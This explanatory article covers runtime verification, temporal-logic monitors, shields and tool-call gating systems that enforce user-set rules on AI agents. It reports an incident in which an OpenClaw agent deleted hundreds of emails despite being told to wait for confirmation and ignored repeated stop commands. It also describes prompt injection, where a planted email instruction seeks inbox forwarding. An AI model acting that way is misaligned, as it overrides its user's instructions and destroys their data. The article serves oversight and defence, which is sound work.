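# Runtime monitors that let end users enforce their own rules on AI agents

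## What it takes to set an enforceable limit on an AI agent

A runtime monitor is a program that checks another program's behavior against a stated rule as that program runs. Computer scientists call the field runtime verification, a name that dates from a 2001 workshop. Some of its early tools came from NASA's Ames Research Center, where Klaus Havelund and Grigore Rosu worked on checking spacecraft and rover software. Most of the people who wrote rules for these monitors were specialists.

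AI agents introduce a different kind of rule-writer, the end user, who is the person the agent acts for rather than the developer who built it or the company that deploys it. Someone who lets an agent read their mail and pay their bills may want to set their own limits on what it does, but most end users cannot program or read logical notation. Whether they can set limits that software will enforce depends first on how an agent acts.

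### Agents, traces and monitors

An AI agent is a learned system, usually built around a large language model, that takes actions on someone's behalf. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term for systems that combine language models with ordinary software to run external tools. The model alone only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that specifies an operation and its details, such as the address and body of an email to send or the recipient and amount of a payment. Other software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to determine the next step.

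Goldman (2026) describes such an errand in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Bret Greenstein, an executive at the consulting firm West Monroe, told his agent to get his clothes picked up for dry cleaning. The agent contacted the cleaner, arranged the pickup by email, watched a doorbell camera to confirm it and notified Greenstein. Each of those steps takes at least one tool call. The calls and their results, in order, form a trace, which is the record of what an agent has done and observed so far. Some products keep this record by default. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, stores a transcript of every session on disk.

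A rule about a trace relies on predicates, which are yes-or-no tests on an action or a state. A few lines of code can evaluate a predicate such as "the payment is over $200" from the tool call. But an email has no field that shows whether "the recipient is a stranger" is true, so a system may need a model, called a judge, to decide whether that predicate holds, and the judge can be wrong.

The monitor sits outside the agent and checks the trace against the rule. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard in which an application asks a service which tools it offers and then sends calls to them. As Yan (2026) explains in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a proxy between the application and the service can see both the list of tools and every call, and can apply the user's rules before it forwards anything.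 A monitor that decides before an action takes effect, called a gate, can stop a $900 payment, while one that only reads the log afterwards can only report it.

Given the trace so far and the next proposed call, a gate has five possible responses:

- allow the call;
- block it, and let the agent look for another way to do its task;
- ask the user, and hold the call until an answer comes;
- replace the call with a milder one, for instance saving an email as a draft instead of sending it;
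- stop the agent, by cutting off its access to tools.

These can overlap. For actions that the user can reverse, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has cancelled it.

### The inbox that an instruction did not protect

Most people who want to limit an agent simply tell it what not to do in the prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. A capable model will usually comply, but a widely discussed failure in February 2026 showed that compliance isn't guaranteed.

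Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence group, had been using OpenClaw, an assistant that its website says clears the inbox, sends emails and manages the calendar (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*). She tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble, then pointed it at her real one. She asked the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." It began deleting anyway, according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces.

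Yue's timestamped screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop at 6:02, and told it again in capitals at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands throughout. A comment in one command described a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on the agent's keep list, and a comment in another described a loop that would run until the old mail was gone. Yue could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer. Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* quotes the agent as later saying that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

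Yue attributed the failure to compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session outgrows that limit, the software around the model replaces earlier parts with a shorter summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and she wrote that the agent lost her original instruction in the process. But when Yue asked the agent whether it remembered being told not to act, it answered that it did and that it had violated the instruction. That reply is weak evidence, since the model wrote it after the event in response to her question. Whether the agent lost the instruction or disobeyed it, nothing required Yue's confirmation before the delete commands ran, and her later messages were only more text for the same model to read.

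Yue called her mishap a "rookie mistake", and better models may follow instructions more reliably, but even small failure rates add up over a long run of actions. Models do seem to be getting harder to mislead. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* page, which covers hostile text planted in what an agent reads, cites a 2026 contest with 272,000 attacks in which success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures give a sense of scale but do not measure the failure Yue met, because her agent faced no attacker. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95 percent accuracy on single steps becomes chaotic over twenty. If errors are independent, the chance of twenty clean steps is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. Likewise, an agent that respected its owner's instruction 99.5 percent of the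 time would have about a 37 percent chance of getting through two hundred emails without a breach. OpenClaw's developers still advise hard enforcement for any action whose worst outcome the user could not accept.

By "hard enforcement", OpenClaw's developers mean enforcement outside the model. In an older version of their guidance, they call guardrails in the system prompt "soft guidance only" and contrast them with tool policies, approvals for commands and sandboxing, which confines the agent to a closed-off part of the machine. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code. The program surrounding the model enforces the permission rules, and instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the program permits. The program checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and applies the first match, so an "allow" rule cannot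 override a "deny" rule.

OpenClaw also has an enforced counterpart to "confirm before acting". According to its documentation, its settings for running commands on the user's computer can block every command, permit only those on a list, or permit everything. A separate setting determines when the program asks for approval, from never to always. For a machine with one trusted owner, the default is to permit everything and never ask, which the developers describe as a deliberate choice about user experience.

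Switching the setting to "always" would have required Yue's approval for each command the agent ran on her mail, but the limit she had in mind was about emails. Her agent used the same sort of typed command to search the inbox and to delete from it, so the program would have interrupted her for harmless searches too. She could also have allowed hundreds of deletions by approving a single command that contained a loop.

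A gate also has to cover every route to the action. Michael and Roesner found that ChatGPT asked for approval before using a connected service but, in the mode where it controls a remote browser, opened Gmail without asking. The agent must also be unable to loosen its own rules, which is why OpenClaw bars its agent from rewriting the two command settings just described. Finally, the gate needs access to the facts its rule depends on. Yan built a proxy in which a language model sorts tools by their consequences, such as spending or deleting, using each tool's name, description and input format. The proxy does not check the contents of individual calls, so it can identify a tool that spends money but not how much a particular call will spend. When no rule applies or the model's label is uncertain, the proxy asks the user instead of letting the call through.

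### Whose limits

Banning email deletion for every OpenClaw user would have saved Yue's inbox, but it would also have defeated one of the product's main purposes. Her limit was personal, and Michael and Roesner distinguish product-level permissions, which apply the same policy to all users of an agent, from user-level permissions, which vary by person. In their example, a company might block its agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. That policy is too strict for a traveller who wants to use a small specialist booking service and too loose for someone who never wants an agent to send the details to anyone, and changing the list of airlines would not satisfy both.

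Product-level limits are still needed. A customer-service agent, for example, deals with many people whose aims conflict, and Michael and Roesner point out that no single customer should be able to determine what it may do. The case for personal limits is stronger when an agent handles one person's own affairs, because the same action can help one owner and harm another. Among the harms Michael and Roesner cite is a *Guardian* report of September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse had given out a user's home address without permission, and that a buyer then turned up at his house. Many other people selling furniture would want their agent to give the buyer an address.

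A personal limit is also different from the boundary of a task. Yan uses "overreach" for actions beyond what the task called for, such as reading someone's bank transactions, unasked, to help with a trip budget. But an action can be part of the task and still cross a limit. For example, someone who asks for a ride to the airport may want the agent to check with them before it pays. A monitor that checks only whether actions fit the task will therefore miss some of the limits its user cares about.

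### Four rules for one assistant

Suppose an assistant can read, send and delete its owner's email and can make payments from her account. She has four rules, and she states them as anyone might:

- R1, "send no one more than $200 a day." This takes counting, because a payment of $150 may be fine at noon and a breach at three o'clock if the same person has already received $100.
- R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed." This concerns the order of events: the delete command looks the same in both cases, and only an earlier confirmation in the trace makes it acceptable.
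- R3, "do not tell strangers about my health." This turns on meaning, since a program has to work out who counts as a stranger and which sentences reveal something about her health.
- R4, "always answer my mother." This is a duty to act, which the assistant can fail by doing nothing at all, and then there is no call for a gate to block.

All four are standing rules. She sets them once, and they apply to every later action they cover. R2 is close to what Yue asked of her agent.

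Researchers and companies have taken three broad approaches to enforcing rules like these. The first is to write each rule in a formal language, such as temporal logic, which describes the order of events, and derive the monitor from the formula. The second is to have a model or the user judge each action as it comes up. In the third, the user writes rules in plain language, and a model translates them into checks that ordinary software runs.

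## The case for formal rules and how they become monitors and shields

People who favour formal rules want a limit to hold whatever the learned system does, so they argue that it belongs in a small program outside the agent. Nobody can inspect a large language model and prove that it will never delete an email without confirmation, but a programmer can read and verify a few lines of code that check every delete command against a list of confirmations.

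*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) made this argument before today's agents existed, for computer hardware too complex to verify in full. The hardware's designers may have good reason to trust it, but they need certainty about a few critical properties. The paper proposed attaching a small component, a shield, that watches the hardware's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it has to. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The controller may depend on car sensors, pedestrian buttons and the weather, but the shield enforces only three rules: the two roads never have green together, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red on both. Software generated this shield in a fraction of a second, using 41 logic gates and 5 one-bit memory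 cells. An engineer could certify those few parts instead of the whole controller, and would not have to repeat the work each time the controller changed.

The same reasoning applies to a personal assistant whose supplier may replace the underlying model overnight. The owner's rule and the program that checks it can stay the same, but someone first has to state the rule precisely enough for a program to check.

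### Writing a rule in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, adds a few operators about order to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". It treats a trace as a sequence of positions, with certain predicates true at each one. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first position. The main operators are:

- X p, "next p": p holds at the next position.
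- F p, "eventually p": p holds now or at some later position.
- G p, "always p": p holds now and at every later position.
- p U q, "p until q": q holds now or at some later position, and p holds at every position before that.

"Until", written U, is the basic operator. F p is short for "true until p", and G p means that "not p" never happens. U is stricter than the English word "until" because p U q fails if q never happens. Someone who tells an assistant "don't delete this until I confirm" has not promised to confirm, but translating the instruction with U would require a confirmation. This is one of several ways people misread LTL.

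Rules about permission are often easier to state by looking back. The past-time operator O p, "once p", holds if p is true now or was true at some earlier position. With it, the assistant owner's rule R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed", becomes, for any message x:

G ( delete(x) → O confirm(x) )

The formula means that whenever x is deleted, x has been confirmed at some point. It is more precise than the English rule, sometimes in ways the owner would not expect. For example, a confirmation never expires, so if she confirms a deletion in March and rescues the message from the trash in April, the agent may delete it again in May without a new confirmation.

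The rule needs another operator to let her take a confirmation back. *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties* (Havelund and Roşu, 2002) defines an interval operator, written [p, q), which holds if p was true at some point and q has not been true from that point on. Replacing "O confirm(x)" with "[confirm(x), withdraw(x))" makes a withdrawal cancel any earlier confirmation.

### From a formula to three verdicts

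LTL describes traces that go on forever, but a monitor only ever has the beginning of one. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, deal with this by giving the monitor three possible verdicts on the trace so far:

- violated, if no continuation could satisfy the formula;
- satisfied, if every continuation would satisfy it;
- open, if it could still go either way.

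In their running example, a program must not start a parallel thread before it has finished initialising, which they write as "not spawn, until init". R2 has the same form for a single message a: "not delete(a), until confirm(a)". The verdict stays open until one of these events happens. If the deletion comes first, the rule is permanently violated. If the confirmation comes first, the rule is permanently satisfied, and the monitor can stop watching that message.

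The monitor is itself a small automaton, a set of states with arrows between them that events trigger. Bauer and colleagues build it mechanically:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the infinite traces satisfying it, and translate the formula's negation into a second automaton.
2. In each automaton, find the states from which no continuation could lead to acceptance, and discard them.
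3. Run the trace so far through both. If the formula's automaton has no state left to be in, the verdict is violated. If the negation's automaton has none left, the verdict is satisfied. Otherwise it is open.
4. Combine the two into one machine that is in a single state at a time, and shrink it to the fewest states possible.

The monitor for "not delete(a), until confirm(a)" has three states, one for each verdict. The construction guarantees that a monitor reaches its verdict at the earliest event that determines it. In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but the rules an assistant's owner is likely to want are short. Programs such as LTL3 Tools and Spot generate monitors from formulas automatically.

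A monitor can never report that R2 is "satisfied" for the whole inbox, because another message may always arrive and the agent may delete it. At best, the owner learns that the agent has not broken the rule yet. A monitor also cannot detect that the event required by a strict "until" will never happen. In an example from Spot's documentation, a light must stay red until it turns green. If it stays red forever, the monitor never reports a violation. R4, "always answer my mother", has the same problem, which is an instance of the general limit on monitors that Fred Schneider described in 2000.

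### Running R2 by hand

Rules that refer only to the past can be monitored more simply. Havelund and Roşu noticed that the value of a past-time formula depends only on the current event and on values from one step earlier. For example, "once p" is true now if p is true now or if "once p" was true one step ago. A monitor can therefore discard each event after processing it. It keeps two bits for each subformula, one for the current value and one for the previous value. Their worked example has nine subformulas, so it needs eighteen bits regardless of the trace's length.

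R2 for message a has four subformulas. The outer "always" needs no bit of its own, because the monitor just checks the rest of the formula at every event. When an event arrives, the monitor computes:

```
confirm_now = (event is confirm(a))
once_now    = confirm_now or once_before
delete_now  = (event is delete(a))
rule_now    = (not delete_now) or once_now
```

It then copies the "now" values into the "before" values and waits for the next event. If rule_now is false, the agent has broken the rule.

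Suppose the owner confirms the deletion of message a, and the agent then deletes a and tries to delete b. With one copy of the monitor for each message, the bits run as follows (1 for true, 0 for false):

| Event | Once confirm(a) | Rule for a | Once confirm(b) | Rule for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| confirm(a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delete(a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| delete(b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** |

The third event breaks the rule for b. A single monitor with one shared bit for "the owner has confirmed something" would have allowed it, because that bit turned to 1 at the first event and stays there. One confirmation would have covered every message in the inbox, so each message needs its own copy of the monitor.

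The copies add little overhead. They are all in the same state until the owner confirms something, so a program can store only the identifiers of confirmed messages. A similar method works for R1, the limit of $200 a day to any one person. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) handles a nearly identical rule by keeping a separate running total for each recipient and day.

Bauer and colleagues use such monitors only to detect violations. A monitor can act as a gate only if the software evaluates delete(b) before the mail service receives it. If the answer is 0, the gate drops the call and leaves its stored bits as they were, because the deletion never happened.

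### Why blocking the last step can be too late

Blocking works for R2 because an agent can always refrain from deleting. It works less well when the world keeps moving.

Suppose a cleaning robot must never run out of charge away from its dock. Each move changes its distance from the dock by at most one step and uses one unit of charge, and standing still away from the dock also uses one unit. The robot is five steps from the dock with six units left. If it moves one step further out, it will be six steps away with five units, which is too few to get back. It will not have broken the rule yet, so a monitor that looks only for a breach will not report a problem.

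If the robot now heads straight home, after four moves it will be two steps from the dock with one unit of charge left. The next move will empty the battery one step short of the dock. A gate could block that move, but standing still or moving in any other direction would also empty the battery. The gate would have had to intervene five moves earlier, when the robot still had enough charge to get back.

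The safe states can be found by working backwards from the breaches, which are the states where the robot has no charge and is at least one step from the dock. With one unit of charge at two or more steps, every choice leads to a breach. The same is true of two units at three or more steps, and so on. The remaining states, where the charge is at least the distance to the dock, are safe. A gate that keeps the robot in these states will always allow a step towards the dock. It will allow standing still only if the charge exceeds the distance by at least one, and a step outwards only if it exceeds the distance by at least two, because that step uses a unit of charge and adds one to the distance.

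### How to compute a shield

Bloem and colleagues' shields work on this principle, and Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted them to agents that learn. Their method generalises the robot calculation:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton with some states marked as violations.
2. Describe the environment in a second automaton, which can be coarse but must include everything that could really happen.
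3. Pair the two, so that each combined state records both the status of the rule and the condition of the world.
4. Treat the result as a game between the agent and the environment. Remove every state from which the environment could force a violation, and repeat until there is nothing more to remove. The states left over are the winning region.
5. At run time, allow an action only if every outcome the model permits stays inside the winning region.

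The environment in this game is an opponent that may do anything the model allows. If thick carpet can make a step use two units of charge, the shield must allow for every step using two, and the winning region shrinks to the states in which the charge is at least twice the distance home.

One of Alshiekh and colleagues' examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The rule requires that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the inflow valve stay in each position for at least three seconds to limit wear. In the model of the tank, between one and two litres flow in each second when the valve is open. Pairing the rule with the model gives a game of 602 states. The resulting shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could then make it overflow. The 93-litre limit follows from the rule and the model together, so nobody had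 to write it.

Alshiekh and colleagues proved that an agent with one of these shields cannot break the rule as long as the real environment behaves as the model allows. They also proved that the shield blocks no more than it must. It forbids an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and with events so far, allowing that action would create a risk of violation that no later choice could remove.

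A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving the agent a list of safe actions, or afterward, by checking the agent's choice and replacing it if it is unsafe. The second arrangement suits an assistant that somebody else has already trained, because it requires no change to the agent.

### The early experiments

The first tests used small reinforcement learners, programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues tried four settings. In a driving simulation, the learner without a shield was still crashing into walls at the end of training, while the shielded one never crashed and learned faster. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the player steers a submarine that must surface before its oxygen runs out, a problem similar to the charging robot's. The shield prevented every violation and left the learner's performance unchanged. All the reported times for computing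 a shield are two seconds or less.

These were favourable conditions. The grid worlds in another test came with exact models. In *Seaquest*, the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, while the learner saw only the screen. The experiments show that the method works when the predicates are right and the model is good, but they do not test how often both conditions hold.

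Shields of this kind also sort every action into safe or unsafe, which is no help when every available action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, replaced the yes-or-no answer with a probability. They model the environment as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each possible next state after each action. For every action a, the shield computes v(a), the lowest probability of a later violation that the agent could still achieve after taking a. If v* is the smallest of these values among the available actions, the shield allows a whenever

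δ · v(a) ≤ v*

where δ is a setting between 0 and 1. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing. With δ = 0.5 and a safest action that carries a 1 percent risk, the shield allows anything up to 2 percent.

Because this threshold is relative, the agent always has at least one permitted action. But the same setting would allow an action with an 80 percent risk when the safest action has a 40 percent risk. The values also assume that the agent chooses well from then on, and Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a run of bad choices can still make a violation highly likely. They also considered a fixed ceiling on worst-case risk, but that can leave the agent with no permitted action.

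They tested the shield on the arcade game Pac-Man, with the rule that ghosts should not catch the player. These are the win rates during training:

| Ghosts | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 4% | 40% |
| 3 | 1% | 7% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

Mazes with more ghosts were generally larger. The shield raised the average score in every maze, but it looked only ten steps ahead, which was too few to keep three or four ghosts from surrounding the player. Computing the shield for the largest maze took about six hours on a single processor core. In a second test, with forklifts in a warehouse, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the success rate from 16 to 71 percent.

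### Shields and monitors for learned robots

More recent work relaxes some of the assumptions behind ordinary shields. An ordinary shield needs the current state of the world, but a car's sensors report it slightly late. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to tolerate such delays, and uses both yes-or-no and probabilistic shields in simulated cars to prevent collisions with other road users. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) describes shields that accept noisy sensor readings and shift the agent towards safer actions, where an ordinary shield would only reject unsafe ones. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concerns shields whose Markov decision process is learned rather than given in advance.

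Even simple predicates are hard to evaluate for robots that work from camera images. No sensor reports that "the gripper is holding the object", so someone usually has to train a separate detector for each concept a rule mentions. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines predicates by example instead. A pretrained vision model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar scenes. A predicate consists of reference images, a distance measure for embeddings, and a threshold. It holds when the current camera image is close enough to one of the references. The temporal operators work as they do in LTL.

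In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the rule is that the scene must always resemble them. The distances from four consecutive images to their nearest reference images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The threshold is 0.409, so the fourth image, in which the gripper has closed on the object, breaks the rule.

The monitor's accuracy depends on that threshold, which Kapoor and colleagues set with conformal prediction. This statistical method uses held-out examples to bound the error rate, provided new scenes resemble those examples. They report strong agreement between their monitors and the true state of the simulated world. In principle, someone could define a predicate by taking a few photographs, without writing code, though Kapoor and colleagues expect an engineer to choose the images.

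*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (Zoellner, Manganaris and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to steer a robot as well as to check it. The robot's learned controller proposes several short movements, and a second learned model predicts which predicates each movement is likely to make true. An automaton built from the LTL formula tracks progress, and the system picks the movement most likely to advance it. Neither model is trained on the formula, so a person can give the robot a new formula at run time without retraining, which makes the method attractive for end users. The method worked in simulation and on a real robot, and it clearly outperformed earlier temporal-logic controllers. But it chooses actions based on learned predictions, so it makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the formula can use only predicates from a vocabulary fixed in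 advance.

### What the guarantees assume

Neither monitors nor shields check whether their predicates are recorded correctly. If the software records confirm(a) when the owner confirmed message b, the monitor will apply R2 correctly but to the wrong message. The owner's confirmation also has to come through a channel the agent cannot write to, or the agent could confirm its own deletions.

The monitor must also receive every relevant event. A monitor for R2 would have to break a looped command, like the one in Summer Yue's case, into individual deletions, or refuse the command if it could not.

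The monitor also has no record of events from before it started, and the effect depends on the rule. If the owner installs a monitor for R2 in June, it blocks deletions she confirmed in May, and she has to confirm them again. This is inconvenient but safe. The same gap is dangerous with a rule such as "send nothing after I revoke access". If she revoked access in May, the new monitor still lets the agent send messages.

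Shields also need a sound model of the environment. If the robot's designer assumed that a step always uses one unit of energy, but a step on carpet uses two, the shield will allow a trip that strands the robot. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds once the environment behaves in a way the model excludes. Probabilistic shields have the same weakness, because their risk estimates are only as accurate as the probabilities in the model.

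The need for a model of the environment is an obvious objection to using shields for personal assistants. An assistant deals with any website, correspondent or request, and nobody has a finite model of all that, whereas a robot's model might only have to cover a floor plan and a battery. Alshiekh and colleagues concede that needing a model is the main downside of their approach, but argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state of the environment.

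For many personal rules, however, a plain monitor is enough, and it needs no model of the environment. Bauer and colleagues point out that runtime verification works on black boxes, systems whose inner workings nobody has described, because it deals only with events that occur. When a rule only forbids things, as R1 and R2 do, refusing a call is always safe. Ray bases his account of gates on the fact that a blocked call has no outside effect, so it cannot turn an acceptable trace into a violation. AgentSpec and Agent-C, which apply formal rules to language-model agents, also check the agent's actions without first modelling the whole world.

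The owner gives up foresight about the task. An agent might agree to pay a plumber $300 today, only for R1 to block the payment, which enforces the limit but leaves the plumber unpaid.

The reply fails for rules that events outside the agent's control can break. Suppose the owner wants her bank balance never to fall below zero. She has $1,000, and the agent pays a $300 bill the day before her $900 rent is due. The payment leaves $700, which is within the rule, but the rent overdraws the account the next day, and the agent's gate can't block the landlord's direct debit. The gate would have to stop the $300 payment by looking ahead, as the robot's shield does. In this case, a list of scheduled debits would be a good enough model for that.

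## Formal rules applied to language-model agents

A program can check a tool call without interpreting a language-model agent's free-text reasoning, because tool calls are structured. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason for enforcing rules at the tool call, and other recent systems intercept agents at the same point. These systems differ in what their rules can express and in how much programming a rule needs before it works.

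### Trigger, check, enforce

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, built a small language in which a rule has three main parts:

- The trigger is the event that activates the rule: an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of its task.
- The check is a list of predicates, all of which must be true for the rule to apply.
- The enforcement is what the software does next. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a preset action, or tell the model which rule it was about to break and have it plan again.

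In their example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, but the agent might pay another Bob, such as a new employee. This rule makes the agent ask before it pays anyone outside the family:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". When the agent proposes a transfer, AgentSpec runs the predicate `is_to_family_member`. If it returns false, AgentSpec holds the transfer until the user decides.

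The language has no temporal operators. R2, "delete nothing I have not confirmed", could have a deletion as its trigger, `!is_confirmed` as its check and `stop` as its enforcement. The Python function `is_confirmed` would then have to check the order of events by searching the trace for the right confirmation.

Wang and colleagues first tested hand-written rules on an agent that runs code, giving it 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds, such as posting sensitive files online. They report preventing over 90 percent of unsafe runs, but the agent tried to run code in 422 cases and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, because the agent's code did not contain the flaw it had been told to include. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 percent. The researchers, acting as the user, then inspected the flagged programs and allowed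 58 that they judged harmless to run.

In a second test, a robot agent received household instructions with ten kinds of hazard. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 percent of the hazardous instructions in a category. With rules, it carried out none, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. One rule prevented 96 of the hazards. It lets the robot pour liquid only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, which would include a houseplant but not a laptop. With rules adapted from earlier work, the car obeyed traffic law in all eight driving scenarios.

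Checking the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds on average, excluding time spent waiting for a user or a model to respond. The agents' tasks took 10 to 25 seconds, so the checks themselves add little delay. Wang and colleagues wrote their code rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so their results show how well AgentSpec enforces rules against dangers that someone has already foreseen.

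### Rules about the order of calls

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, put the order of events into the rule language itself. Their system, Agent-C, has four main operators, in which P and Q are tools:

- Forall(P, condition): every call to P meets the condition.
- Exists(P, condition): at least one call to P meets the condition.
- Before(P, condition 1, Q, condition 2): whenever the agent calls P and condition 1 holds, it must already have made a call to Q that meets condition 2.
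- After(P, condition 1, Q, condition 2): whenever the agent calls P and condition 1 holds, it must later make a call to Q that meets condition 2.

R2 needs the third operator:

```
Before(delete(id = x), True, confirm(id = y), x == y)
```

"True" makes the rule cover every deletion, and the last condition requires the confirmation to be for the same message. Agent-C translates this into first-order logic, which can make statements about "every" and "some" position in the trace:

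∀t ( delete(x) at t → ∃t′ < t with confirm(x) at t′ )

In words, whenever the agent deletes x at a time t, x must have been confirmed at an earlier time t′. Conditions can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to stored data. For example, one retail rule in the tests allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Agent-C checks this with a function, `payment_method_same`, that looks up how the customer paid.

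Agent-C checks each proposed call as follows:

1. It adds the call to a copy of the trace and looks up any stored data the rule needs.
2. It passes the trace and the formula to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetical conditions can all be true together.
3. If some continuation of the trace could still satisfy the formula, the call goes ahead.
4. If no continuation could, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

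Agent-C therefore blocks a call only when the verdict would be "violated", and allows it when the verdict is still open. A duty created by After can remain unfulfilled while the agent works. If the agent tries to finish without fulfilling it, Agent-C ends the session with an error.

How the model generates a replacement depends on Agent-C's access to it. With open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, Agent-C can rewind to the start of the call and make the same mistake less likely. Commercial providers do not expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again from the beginning. On retail tasks, an agent using a small open model completed 42 percent of tasks within the rules with rewinding and 37 percent with repeated prompting. After a set number of failures, Agent-C sends the model an error message instead of releasing a call.

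### What 100 percent conformance means

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of 115 retail and 50 airline customer-service tasks in which a language model plays the customer. They added 34 adversarial tasks, in which the customer wants something the company's policy forbids. They measured conformance, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy, and utility, the share in which it also did what the customer legitimately needed.

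The table compares four arrangements. DynaGuard is a language model that judges whether an agent's behaviour follows rules written in plain English. The conformance figures are averages over three open-weight models and all the tasks. The utility figures are for the largest of those models on ordinary retail tasks.

| Guard | Average conformance | Retail utility, largest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 25.5% |
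| DynaGuard | 73.8% | 9.6% |
| AgentSpec | 82.3% | 37.4% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |

On airline tasks with the same large model, AgentSpec had higher utility than Agent-C, at 38.7 percent versus 35.8 percent. Kamath and colleagues also wrote the AgentSpec rules for this comparison, so the AgentSpec scores partly reflect how well they used a rival system's language.

With commercial models, Agent-C raised conformance from 77.4 to 100 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7 to 100 percent for GPT-5. The original abstract of *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that utility rose from 71.8 to 75.2 percent for Claude and from 66.1 to 70.6 percent for GPT-5. The conference abstract gives lower figures, which match the averages of the detailed results. In these, utility rose from 66.1 to 69.3 percent for Claude and from 61.0 to 64.3 percent for GPT-5, a gain of about three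 percentage points for each model.

About half of Claude's improvement in conformance came from the 34 adversarial tasks. Without a guard, Claude followed the policy in 93 percent of ordinary retail tasks but only 24 percent of adversarial ones. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer models may break such policies less often.

The score of 100 percent means that the agents followed the researchers' formulas on these tasks. A correct implementation should get a perfect score, because Kamath and colleagues had already proved that Agent-C releases only calls that comply with its formula. Agent-C would not enforce any part of the retailer's policy that the formula omitted. The utility figures matter because an agent could also obey every prohibition by refusing all requests. Even with Agent-C, Claude failed about three in ten ordinary tasks.

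The harm scores are a more independent check, because the researchers listed by hand the sequence of calls that counted as harmful in each adversarial task. Claude completed the harmful sequence in 29 percent of adversarial retail tasks without a guard and in none with Agent-C.

The tests provide weaker evidence about confirmations. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool, `action_confirmed`, to record a customer's approval. Because the agent calls this tool itself, a formula that requires the call can establish only that the agent reported an approval.

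### Permissions that change with the task

Progent's rules resemble permissions, in that each one allows or forbids a tool, with conditions on the tool's arguments. Progent blocks any call that no rule covers. A language model drafts a new set of rules for each task and revises it as the agent gathers more information.

Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent mail to be sent to the user on the chat service Slack, so the model proposes a new policy that also permits reading mail and posting messages. An SMT solver checks whether the new policy permits any call that the old one didn't. If it does, a person or an automatic setting must approve it before it takes effect. Otherwise it takes effect at once. If a hidden instruction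 in one of the emails leads the model to propose a new permission to forward the inbox to an attacker, that permission has no effect until the approver accepts it.

Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of such planted instructions, from 39.9 to 1.0 percent.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) finds that Progent's guarantees are only as good as its hand-written policies, which are prone to error. It also warns that hostile text in a tool's output could lead the update step to loosen a policy. The solver and the approval step in Progent's current version address this problem.

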